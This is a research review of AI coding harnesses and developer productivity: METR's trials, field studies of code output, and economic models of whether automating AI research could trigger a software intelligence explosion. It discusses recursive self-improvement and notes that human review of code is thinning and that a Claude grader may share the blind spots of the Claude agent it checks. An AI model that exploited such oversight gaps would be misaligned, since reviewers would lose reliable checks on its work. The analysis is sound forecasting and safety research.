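The tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, so METR adjusted for the developers' own predictions of how long each task would take without it. After this adjustment, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The raw averages showed a 34% increase.

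The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. Programmers can therefore be wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, as well as by how much.

Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they already knew how to do. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may help much more.

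### New users and a possible mismatch

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a blog post about the paper, Willison (2025) objects that these tools take time to learn and that 56% of the developers had never used Cursor. METR had checked for such an effect and found that developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who had not, and that leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. A commenter on *On METR's AI Coding RCT* who had advised METR on its statistics says that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better Cursor users by the end.

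These checks make it unlikely that a lack of basic skills explains the slowdown, but they can't rule out that months of practice would help. At publication, the only developer known to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor was about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later told METR that they had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. That developer had been slower with AI, and with both included, the estimated speedup for experienced users is about zero.

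Some users also argued that Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked much better in Claude Code than in Cursor. METR's paper responds to the broader objection that developers did not get the best out of the model. The developers used Cursor's agent in 55% of the tasks with AI, so many of them used the best harness Cursor offered. The model usually generated only a few thousand tokens per request, but earlier studies that found speed-ups had also used few tokens. Still, Becker and colleagues accept that a better harness might have sped developers up, for example by running many attempts and having a model choose the best. They did not test this, so the trial does not settle the objection about the harness.

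### Why the follow-up stopped working

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reported these changes in the time per task when developers could use AI:

| Trial and group | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
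| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the new data very weak evidence of how much. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the refusals.

Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Some were also less likely to finish tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

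METR says these problems affected a minority of tasks and developers, which limits the bias, but a minority of tasks can account for most of the gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. AI saves 31% overall, but if the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial measures only 10%. METR's data show some sign of this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest.

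Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Suppose a developer supervises agents on three tasks at once and finishes all three in an hour, when each would have taken 45 minutes by hand. Recording an hour for each task makes it look as if tasks take a third longer with AI, although the developer's hourly output has more than doubled.

### A company that doubled its code changes

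Counting finished work avoids the need to time each task. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the shared code. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

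The average active developer's output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. He and colleagues estimated AI's contribution by comparing the change in each developer's output after they adopted AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer adopted AI, and the rest grew as the developer used it more. The remainder of the doubling occurred among AI users and non-users alike. Some of that could also be due to AI, for example through automated reviewers that served everyone, so they put AI's total effect at a factor of between about 1.5 and 2.09.

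Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. More productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code because they write more code overall. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, estimate average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

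The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. It would have shrunk if people had split up their work to inflate the count, as a public target can tempt them to do. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though faults that nobody has noticed, or that someone fixed in another way, would not show up as reversals.

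Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. By then it came to roughly $20 per pull request, which is little compared with an engineer's pay but more than ten times the July 2025 figure.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the gain was not statistically significant. This may partly explain why METR's developers, who worked on large and old projects, did not benefit.

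The company replaced Cursor with Claude Code during the study, but the study can't cleanly separate the effect of the harness from other changes. Most Cursor use came before the target and most Claude Code use after it, so the switch coincided with new models, more experience and pressure to produce more.

### Code completion and agents

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, come closer to comparing harnesses. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated separate effects for code completion, interactive agents and autonomous agents. An interactive agent edits files and runs code while the programmer watches, and an autonomous agent takes a task and returns a pull request. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier, and measured the change in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

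| Measure | Code completion, 2022 | Interactive agents, 2025 | Autonomous agents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

The column for autonomous agents counts only the work the agents submitted themselves, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output. Demirer and colleagues got their main result, that AI raises commits by 180% and releases by 30%, by adding the effects across each row. They did not follow one group of developers through all three kinds of tool.

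The figures are also averages of each developer's percentage change, so someone who rarely wrote code counts as much as someone who wrote a lot. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Weighting the four groups by their earlier output gives a rise of roughly 70% in total commits, compared with the 109% average across developers.

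Programmers may also try new tools when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool look useful. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found 23% more commits after adoption. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, but even if none of it is, the same effect would explain less than half of the rise in commits with interactive agents.

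Agents had a larger effect than code completion, but they also ran on newer models, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the harness. The code completion tool used a single model from 2022, while the agents used models released about three years later. Comparing agents from the same year does little to isolate it either, because people chose their own tools. Commits rose by 199% among adopters of Claude Code, 94% among adopters of OpenAI's Codex and 43% among adopters of GitHub's interactive agent, but Demirer and colleagues suggest that Claude Code, which runs mainly from a command line, may attract more skilled programmers.

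The two field studies also differ on how much newer models helped. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, among developers who had adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. They conclude that better models, more than practice, caused the later gains. The other study, by He and colleagues, found no extra gain for AI users over non-users after that release or two others, but few non-users were left to compare with, and its method cannot detect a benefit that reached everyone in the same month. Anthropic also updated Claude Code during this period, so part of the apparent gain from better models could come from a better harness.

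### Where gains disappear between code and use

Code completion and interactive agents increase lines of code by over 200%, but releases by 20% or less. Some of this gap is probably due to AI writing longer code for the same job. Demirer and colleagues attribute the rest to the human work that each stage still needs, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release.

They describe this with a simple model. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, while people put the same effort as before into the next stage. The output of the next stage then grows by a factor of

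G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage responds to a small increase in its input, and σ measures how easily more of that input can replace human effort. The values that best fit the results for code completion are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which make ρ equal to −3. With these values, tripling the code raises the next stage's output by 53%, and unlimited code raises it by only 59%. Five such steps separate lines of code from releases, so unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%.

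The model does not account for the time programmers can move from writing code to reviewing it, which would raise this limit. It also fits two parameters to only five results, so it is better as an illustration than as a forecast.

Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, more than the model allows for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents also helping with later stages, such as summarising changes. If so, a harness that tests and documents its changes could raise final output more than one that just produces code faster. The evidence for this is mixed, because releases rose by 29% among adopters of Claude Code but barely changed among adopters of Codex or GitHub's interactive agent.

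Review became a bottleneck at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from one fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by automated tools rose from 19% to 84%. The company therefore kept its output rising partly by having people check less of it. Whether this removes the bottleneck or just delays the work of fixing faults depends on how many faults the automated reviewers miss, which He and colleagues did not measure.

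Other studies also find reviewers under pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public repositories, 1,278 of them from AI developers and the rest from larger organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that used it. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that the growing number of pull requests pushes teams to use AI for review. The paper also reports that 79% of developers used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing.

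Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Android apps and Chrome extensions increased too. But total use of each month's new products in their first three months did not rise in any of the three stores, measured by downloads or, for iPhone apps, by the number of ratings. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have time to find and try them.

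Releases and new apps are also incomplete measures of output. One release can contain five improvements and another fifty, and many programmers work on existing products or on software that only their employer uses. The small rise in releases and the flat use of new apps therefore don't rule out larger gains in these kinds of work.

### A trial that could isolate the harness

Researchers could measure what a harness adds to output per worker by giving everyone the same model and randomly assigning people to harnesses. For example, a large company could fix one version of the model for six months and give half of its programmers a plain command-line harness and the other half a harness that also plans, tests and reviews the work. Nobody would have to work without AI, so fewer people should refuse to take part than in METR's trials. Programmers could also run several agents at once, because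 the researchers would measure each programmer's total output over the period instead of the time spent on each task.

METR has considered assigning each developer to work with or without AI, but expects that more developers would refuse and that the results would be less precise. Comparing harnesses avoids much of the refusal problem but not the loss of precision. If programmers' output varies by about 50% after adjusting for their past output, detecting a 20% difference between two harnesses would take about 120 people in each group. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 430 in each, which is more people in total than He and colleagues had.

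Trials should mainly measure accepted work. Reviewers who don't know which harness a programmer used could judge whether each change is good enough and how much it is worth. Researchers could check months later whether the change is still in use. They could also calculate the cost per accepted change by recording the hours programmers and reviewers spend and the cost of running the agents.

Assigning whole teams to each harness would be safer than assigning individuals, because programmers review each other's code. If individuals were assigned, a harness that produced many changes could slow down the colleagues in the other group who review them, which would make that harness look better by comparison. Assigning teams requires still more people. The trial should also last several months, since people may need practice with an unfamiliar harness. A harness that works well with one model may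 work badly with another, so a full trial would need at least two models, each with both harnesses.

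## Economic models of the feedback into AI development

Suppose an AI researcher spends half of the week on work that agents can speed up, such as writing code, and half on work they can't. If a better harness makes the first half eight times faster, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625 of a week, so the researcher gets about 1.78 times as much done per week. Even if agents did the first half instantly, the researcher would get at most twice as much done, because the other half would take as long as before.

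If a share s of the work becomes v times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − s + s/v)

A harness can raise either v or s. In the example, doubling the agent's speed to v = 16 lifts the total only from 1.78 to 1.88, while extending the original eightfold speed-up to three quarters of the work lifts it to 2.91. A harness that lets agents take on a new kind of task can therefore speed up research more than one that makes them faster at tasks they already do. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, names these two quantities and the strength of bottlenecks as the main determinants of AI's effect on a research field.

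The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of coding and other work. Researchers can often change the mix when code becomes cheap. Instead of spending a day deciding which of two designs to test, they can build both. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. For researchers who divide their time in the best way, the speed-up becomes

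[s·v^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 this is the earlier formula. At σ = 1 it becomes v^s.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Half the work becomes 8 times faster | Half the work becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed mix) | 1.78 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.83 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.50 | no limit |

This requires researchers to shift time from coding to their other work. If a project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, a researcher who still spends half the week coding produces eight times as much code but finishes no more research.

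### Computing power as a second input

Researchers test many of their ideas by training models. That takes computing power, and a harness that speeds up the researchers doesn't supply any more of it. Economists often describe such a process with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour from both people and AI agents, and α is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ now refers to labour and compute, not to two kinds of work. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = K^α·L^(1−α). With equal weights and fixed compute, extra labour has these effects:

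| Elasticity between labour and compute | 4 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 | no limit |

The elasticity of substitution hardly matters when the gain is small. A harness that adds 10% to effective labour raises output by 4.8% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 4.9% at an elasticity of 1. The dispute over the elasticity's value is about what happens once AI multiplies research labour a hundredfold or more.

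Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily compute and labor can replace each other, based on the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a laboratory should use more compute per employee, and the increase should be larger if compute is a better substitute for labor. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make the two inputs good substitutes.

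They then assumed that a useful experiment has to be close in size to the largest current models. Such experiments become more expensive as those models grow, even while each unit of compute gets cheaper. With near-frontier experiments as the second input, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

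The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of possible experiments never changed. The one-third figure is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments took the rest.

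Others have used estimates of elasticity from other parts of the economy. The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7, and researchers at Epoch AI argued that such a value would soon halt any acceleration that relied on software alone. With a value of 0.7, the formula above implies that AI research could never go more than about six times faster on fixed compute.

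Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could change society, disputes the comparison in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It points out that economists usually estimate such elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by several powers of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And when algorithms become more efficient, the same compute runs more experiments, so compute isn't really a fixed input.

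Forethought responds to the objection that only near-frontier experiments count by arguing that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world's capacity for such experiments shrank, as training runs grew faster than the supply of compute. This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero. Forethought's own range, from about 0.83 to 1, is less well supported. It comes largely from a judgement, partly based on talking to AI researchers, that a maximum speed-up below 10-fold is implausible and one below 30-fold is doubtful.

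### The feedback condition

So far the extra labour has come from outside the model. In a feedback loop, research improves AI, and the better AI supplies more research labour. But researchers make the easiest improvements first, so each further one takes more effort, which works against the loop.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether AI progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips once AI can do all the research. Such acceleration is a software intelligence explosion, where "software" means everything except hardware, including algorithms, data and scaffolding. In the paper's simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month and learns enough from two papers to double the efficiency of AI software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, then four, and so on.

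| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed (months taken), ideas get harder quickly | Papers needed (months taken), ideas get harder slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 (2 months) | 2 (2 months) |
| Second | 2 | 6 (3 months) | 3 (1.5 months) |
| Third | 4 | 18 (4.5 months) | 4.5 (1.1 months) |

If the number of papers needed for each doubling of efficiency triples every time, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before and progress peters out. If the number rises by only half, each doubling takes 25% less time. Taken literally, the second case implies infinite efficiency after eight months, so physical limits would have to slow progress before then.

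The usual equation behind such examples is

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when people or agents working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and compute for experiments is no constraint, R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate then rises with A only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if

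r = λ/β > 1

The quantity r, the returns to research, is roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

The condition for an explosion is harder to meet if research also needs compute for experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, labour's contribution is scaled by its weight in the production function, so r becomes λ(1 − α)/β, which halves it when the weights are equal. At any elasticity below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible because even a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion.

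### What the estimates of r can support

Dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of r. Forethought relies most on data from image recognition, where Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). For other kinds of software, the central estimates range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

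To account for what these figures leave out, Forethought then raises r by up to a factor of two for improvements, such as scaffolding, that multiply the gains from better training, and plausibly by another factor of two for new capabilities. This gives a range of 1 to 4. Researchers made the past gains while compute was growing fast, so Forethought lowers the range to 0.5 to 2 for fixed compute. The higher values apply if "improvements like prompting and scaffolding can go a long way".

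The adjustment for scaffolding rests on weak evidence. Forethought cites a survey of post-training techniques by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, in which a single technique often improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. But r compares growth rates, so a one-time fivefold gain in performance raises the level of A and doesn't change r unless researchers keep finding such techniques at a steady or rising rate. The survey didn't measure that rate, and reruns of old harness versions have so far shown little improvement over time.

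In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) turn the model into a forecast. They start from AI that replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume this initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, and that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also assume that r falls towards zero as software nears its limits, which they place 6 to 16 powers of ten above the starting point. They hold the elasticity between labour and compute at 1.

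In about 60% of their simulations, AI advances in one year by more than three years' worth of progress at recent rates, and in about 20% by more than ten years' worth. Much of this comes from the initial jump, because the feedback is weak at the median r. In their model, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r−1)) times as long as the last, where p is λ times labour's weight. With r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, each doubling takes 97% as long as the one before. Progress can also be fast for a while even if each doubling takes longer than the last. In Forethought's example with r = 0.7 and a first doubling in one month, software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

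Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that the estimate of the distance to the limits involves a fair amount of guesswork. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also questions the usual method of inferring the returns from past growth, because limits on parallel work could reduce what a sudden, large increase in AI researchers achieves.

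Epoch AI has also published two corrections to estimates of r. The first would raise r, because software progress now looks closer to tenfold a year than the threefold behind some earlier estimates. The second would lower it, because much of the measured gain may come from a few innovations that help more as training runs grow. Two such innovations, both part of the move from an older type of network to the modern transformer, account for most of the efficiency gain in one set of experiments. Estimates of r include gains attributed to research effort that partly came from scaling up compute, and those gains would stop if compute stopped growing.

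The post concludes that an explosion is less likely than its author had thought, and it gives about a 15% chance of software progress of five orders of magnitude in a year. Forethought's post on compute bottlenecks gives 10% to 40% for nearly the same event, so the two estimates are closer than the posts' arguments suggest. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives about a 50% chance that the software loop alone sustains an acceleration, but this is a much weaker condition than five orders of magnitude in a year.

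### Better workers and more of them

In the simplest of these models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, though Forethought itself notes that intelligence matters a great deal in research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) drops the replacement assumption and splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

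An explosion then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, as in the fixed-mix calculation. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the amount AI systems can do per unit of compute grows about 2.5-fold each year, while laboratory staff grow about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors gives returns of 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold. For capability, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 by combining the growth of METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite. From that spread, Tadepalli infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This inference is fragile because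 METR chose the tasks for testing, and they may not resemble a researcher's usual work.

Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though he says this share is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of them. The model assumes an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks and leaves out compute for training and experiments, so the true conditions could be stricter.

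A harness can change how much compute a task needs and which tasks AI can do. One that halves the tokens per task doubles the AI labour that a fixed set of chips can supply. One that adds planners and evaluators may make new tasks possible but use compute that other agents need. Anthropic's game-making harness, for example, succeeded but cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. If Tadepalli is right that compute is the tighter limit, harnesses that save compute could matter more for feedback into AI development than their benchmark scores suggest.

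### A one-time gain and a lasting rise in growth

Suppose a better harness raises a laboratory's research output by 10%. The extra research produces better AI, which adds another 4%, or 40% of the first gain. If each later round also adds 40% of the one before, the next gains are 1.6% and 0.64%, and the total approaches 10%/(1 − 0.4) = 16.7%. Research output settles at a higher level, but its growth rate does not permanently rise. The total would have no limit only if each round added at least as much as the one before.

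Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the actual loop is to that point. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, and multiply three quantities:

- the returns to research, which they put at about 1;
- the rise in research effort for each additional point on the index;
- the response of capability to better algorithms, about 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, or 2.7.

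The product exceeds 1 if each point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even if AI had made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive between those two models, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate, research effort would have risen by about 9% per point.

At 9%, the product is about 0.6, and a 10% harness gain would grow to roughly 24%. The figure is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point has been increasing. The loop could now be stronger than that average, so their calculation doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

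Over time, a lasting increase in the growth rate of AI capability adds much more than a one-time gain. If capability, measured in equivalent training compute, doubled every year, a one-time gain of 10% would put it about seven weeks ahead of schedule. Growth that stayed 10% faster would make capability 41% higher after five years than it would otherwise have been.

The gain from a harness can also be temporary. If a harness adds 10% to research output for six months, and the next model can then do the same things without it, the laboratory has gained 0.6 months of research, or about 18 days. Any later benefit has to come from that extra research.

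Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why agents might produce one-time gains even when they do research alone. Possible improvements hang on a tree, and agents can reach only the lowest share, h. People can reach all of them, but pick more slowly. The share still unpicked is

h·e^(−pP − qQ) + (1 − h)·e^(−pP)

P and Q are the amounts spent on people and on agents, p and q are the rates at which each finds improvements, and h is the share of all improvements that agents can find. If h is 30%, no amount of spending on agents can find more than 30% of the improvements. Once agents have found those, people continue to find the same fraction of what remains for each dollar as before, so agents move progress ahead once but don't make it faster afterward. Two agents are also not worth two researchers, because both agents search the same limited set of improvements.

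A stronger model or a better harness raises h and allows another jump. Frequent jumps could look like steady acceleration from outside. They become self-sustaining only if each generation of agents improves the next by more than the previous generation improved it, which depends on how many improvements lie just above h. Cunningham and Shetty support the general pattern mostly with examples in which agents tuned settings or replaced slow code while people found the new methods. Their model also leaves out the help agents give people, which could speed up work on improvements above h.

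### Are harness improvements special?

Harness work avoids two of the main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion because it needs few compute-heavy experiments and no training run. Forethought therefore treats scaffolding as one way to keep progress going if either obstacle starts to limit it. Its later post adds that AI needs only one route to improvement that isn't blocked by a shortage of compute. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute may well be higher for harness work than for designing new networks.

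It is limited, however. The practice runs that made up most of the cost of Weco AI's search use the same kind of compute that runs AI researchers, so testing more harnesses leaves less compute for other work.

Quick testing and release also change the timing of the feedback more than its strength. In the earlier example, the original 10% grows to 16.2% after three further rounds. Those rounds take three months if each lasts a month, or a year and a half if each has to wait six months for a new model. The total levels off at 16.7% in both cases. To sustain an acceleration, each harness improvement would have to produce a larger fraction of itself in the next round, and Weco's comparison of an improved agent with its engineers' own agent found no such advantage in the final scores.

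Harness gains may also run out sooner. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, and they give elicitation, which includes much harness work, as an example. They warn that this can produce a "growth spurt" that ends because the improved part nears its limit or another part of the process becomes the bottleneck. In the first case, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. In the second, if two necessary processes each take half of the compute, eliminating the compute used by one only doubles overall efficiency.

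One limit on what a harness can get from a fixed model is how well the model does with unlimited attempts and a perfect check of each one. On Kim and colleagues' legal cases, optimising the harness closed much of the gap to that limit but barely raised the limit, so a second harness of the same kind would have much less left to gain. Interactive tasks leave more room for improvement.

New models can again raise the limit on what can be achieved with harnesses. If each model allows the same proportional gain from harnesses, they raise the level of total capability but not its growth rate, except by speeding up research. Harnesses would raise the growth rate directly only if each new model allowed a larger proportional gain than the one before.

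Harnesses can also affect AI development more slowly, through revenue. A harness that makes the current model more useful brings in revenue, which can pay for more chips and so relax the limit that a software-only model holds fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both this economic feedback and technological feedback. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

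Unlike the software loop, this route depends on AI being useful outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could rapidly get better at optimising algorithms while its broader abilities, and the economic output that depends on them, improve at an ordinary pace. A harness built for easily checked research tasks could contribute to that acceleration while adding very little to output elsewhere.

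## Usage records and staff surveys from inside AI laboratories

To estimate how much agents speed up AI development, economists need to know how much more research people do with agents than without them. Anthropic and OpenAI both published internal figures in 2026, but most of these measure lines of code, experiments or hours of agent running time, and researchers disagree about how to convert them into an amount of research. Estimates of the gain for Anthropic's staff range from about 1.5 times to 12 times, partly because they refer to different months. Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because publishing it could help other developers.

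### Anthropic's code records

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that the amount of code its engineers merged per person per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of suggesting it for an engineer to paste. It rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer, and by the second quarter it was eight times the 2024 level. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the merged code before Claude Code came out in February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026.

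Anthropic's staff had chatbots from 2023, and the models behind them improved a lot over the next two years. But code per engineer stayed flat while people had to copy code between the chat window and the editor, and it rose once a harness automated that step. This flat period is the best evidence here that the harness mattered.

But the model changed at the same time as the harness. Anthropic released Claude Code together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could complete tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Claude Opus 3, released a year earlier, could complete tasks that take about four minutes, and a model that weak would probably not have raised output much in any harness. Most of the growth also came later. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, puts code per person at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in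 the second. Code per person more than tripled over those two quarters of 2026, when staff had already had Claude Code for most of a year and were starting to use a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Nobody knows what engineers would have produced with a 2024 model in Claude Code, or with a 2026 model in a chat window. Most plausibly, the model and the harness each made the other more valuable. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5 did about as well on short programming tasks in a year-old version of Claude Code as in a newer one, so later updates to Claude Code may have added less than its introduction did.

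The average also covers more than researchers, because Anthropic counts anyone who has written code for the company in the past twelve months as an active contributor. Some of the growth may therefore be in product code, which brings in revenue but doesn't directly improve the next model.

Anthropic also has a Claude model grade its staff's Claude Code sessions. On the most open-ended problems, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Staff may have become better at choosing and describing problems over that time, and a Claude grader may miss some of the same mistakes as the Claude agent it grades.

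### What staff say about their own output

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and the developers in METR's first trial believed that AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

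Answers to these questions also depend on what people know about this bias. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind.

Surveys can also understate what AI can do. Anthropic used a survey of 16 employees as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) objects that the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same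 answer as one who put it at 45%.

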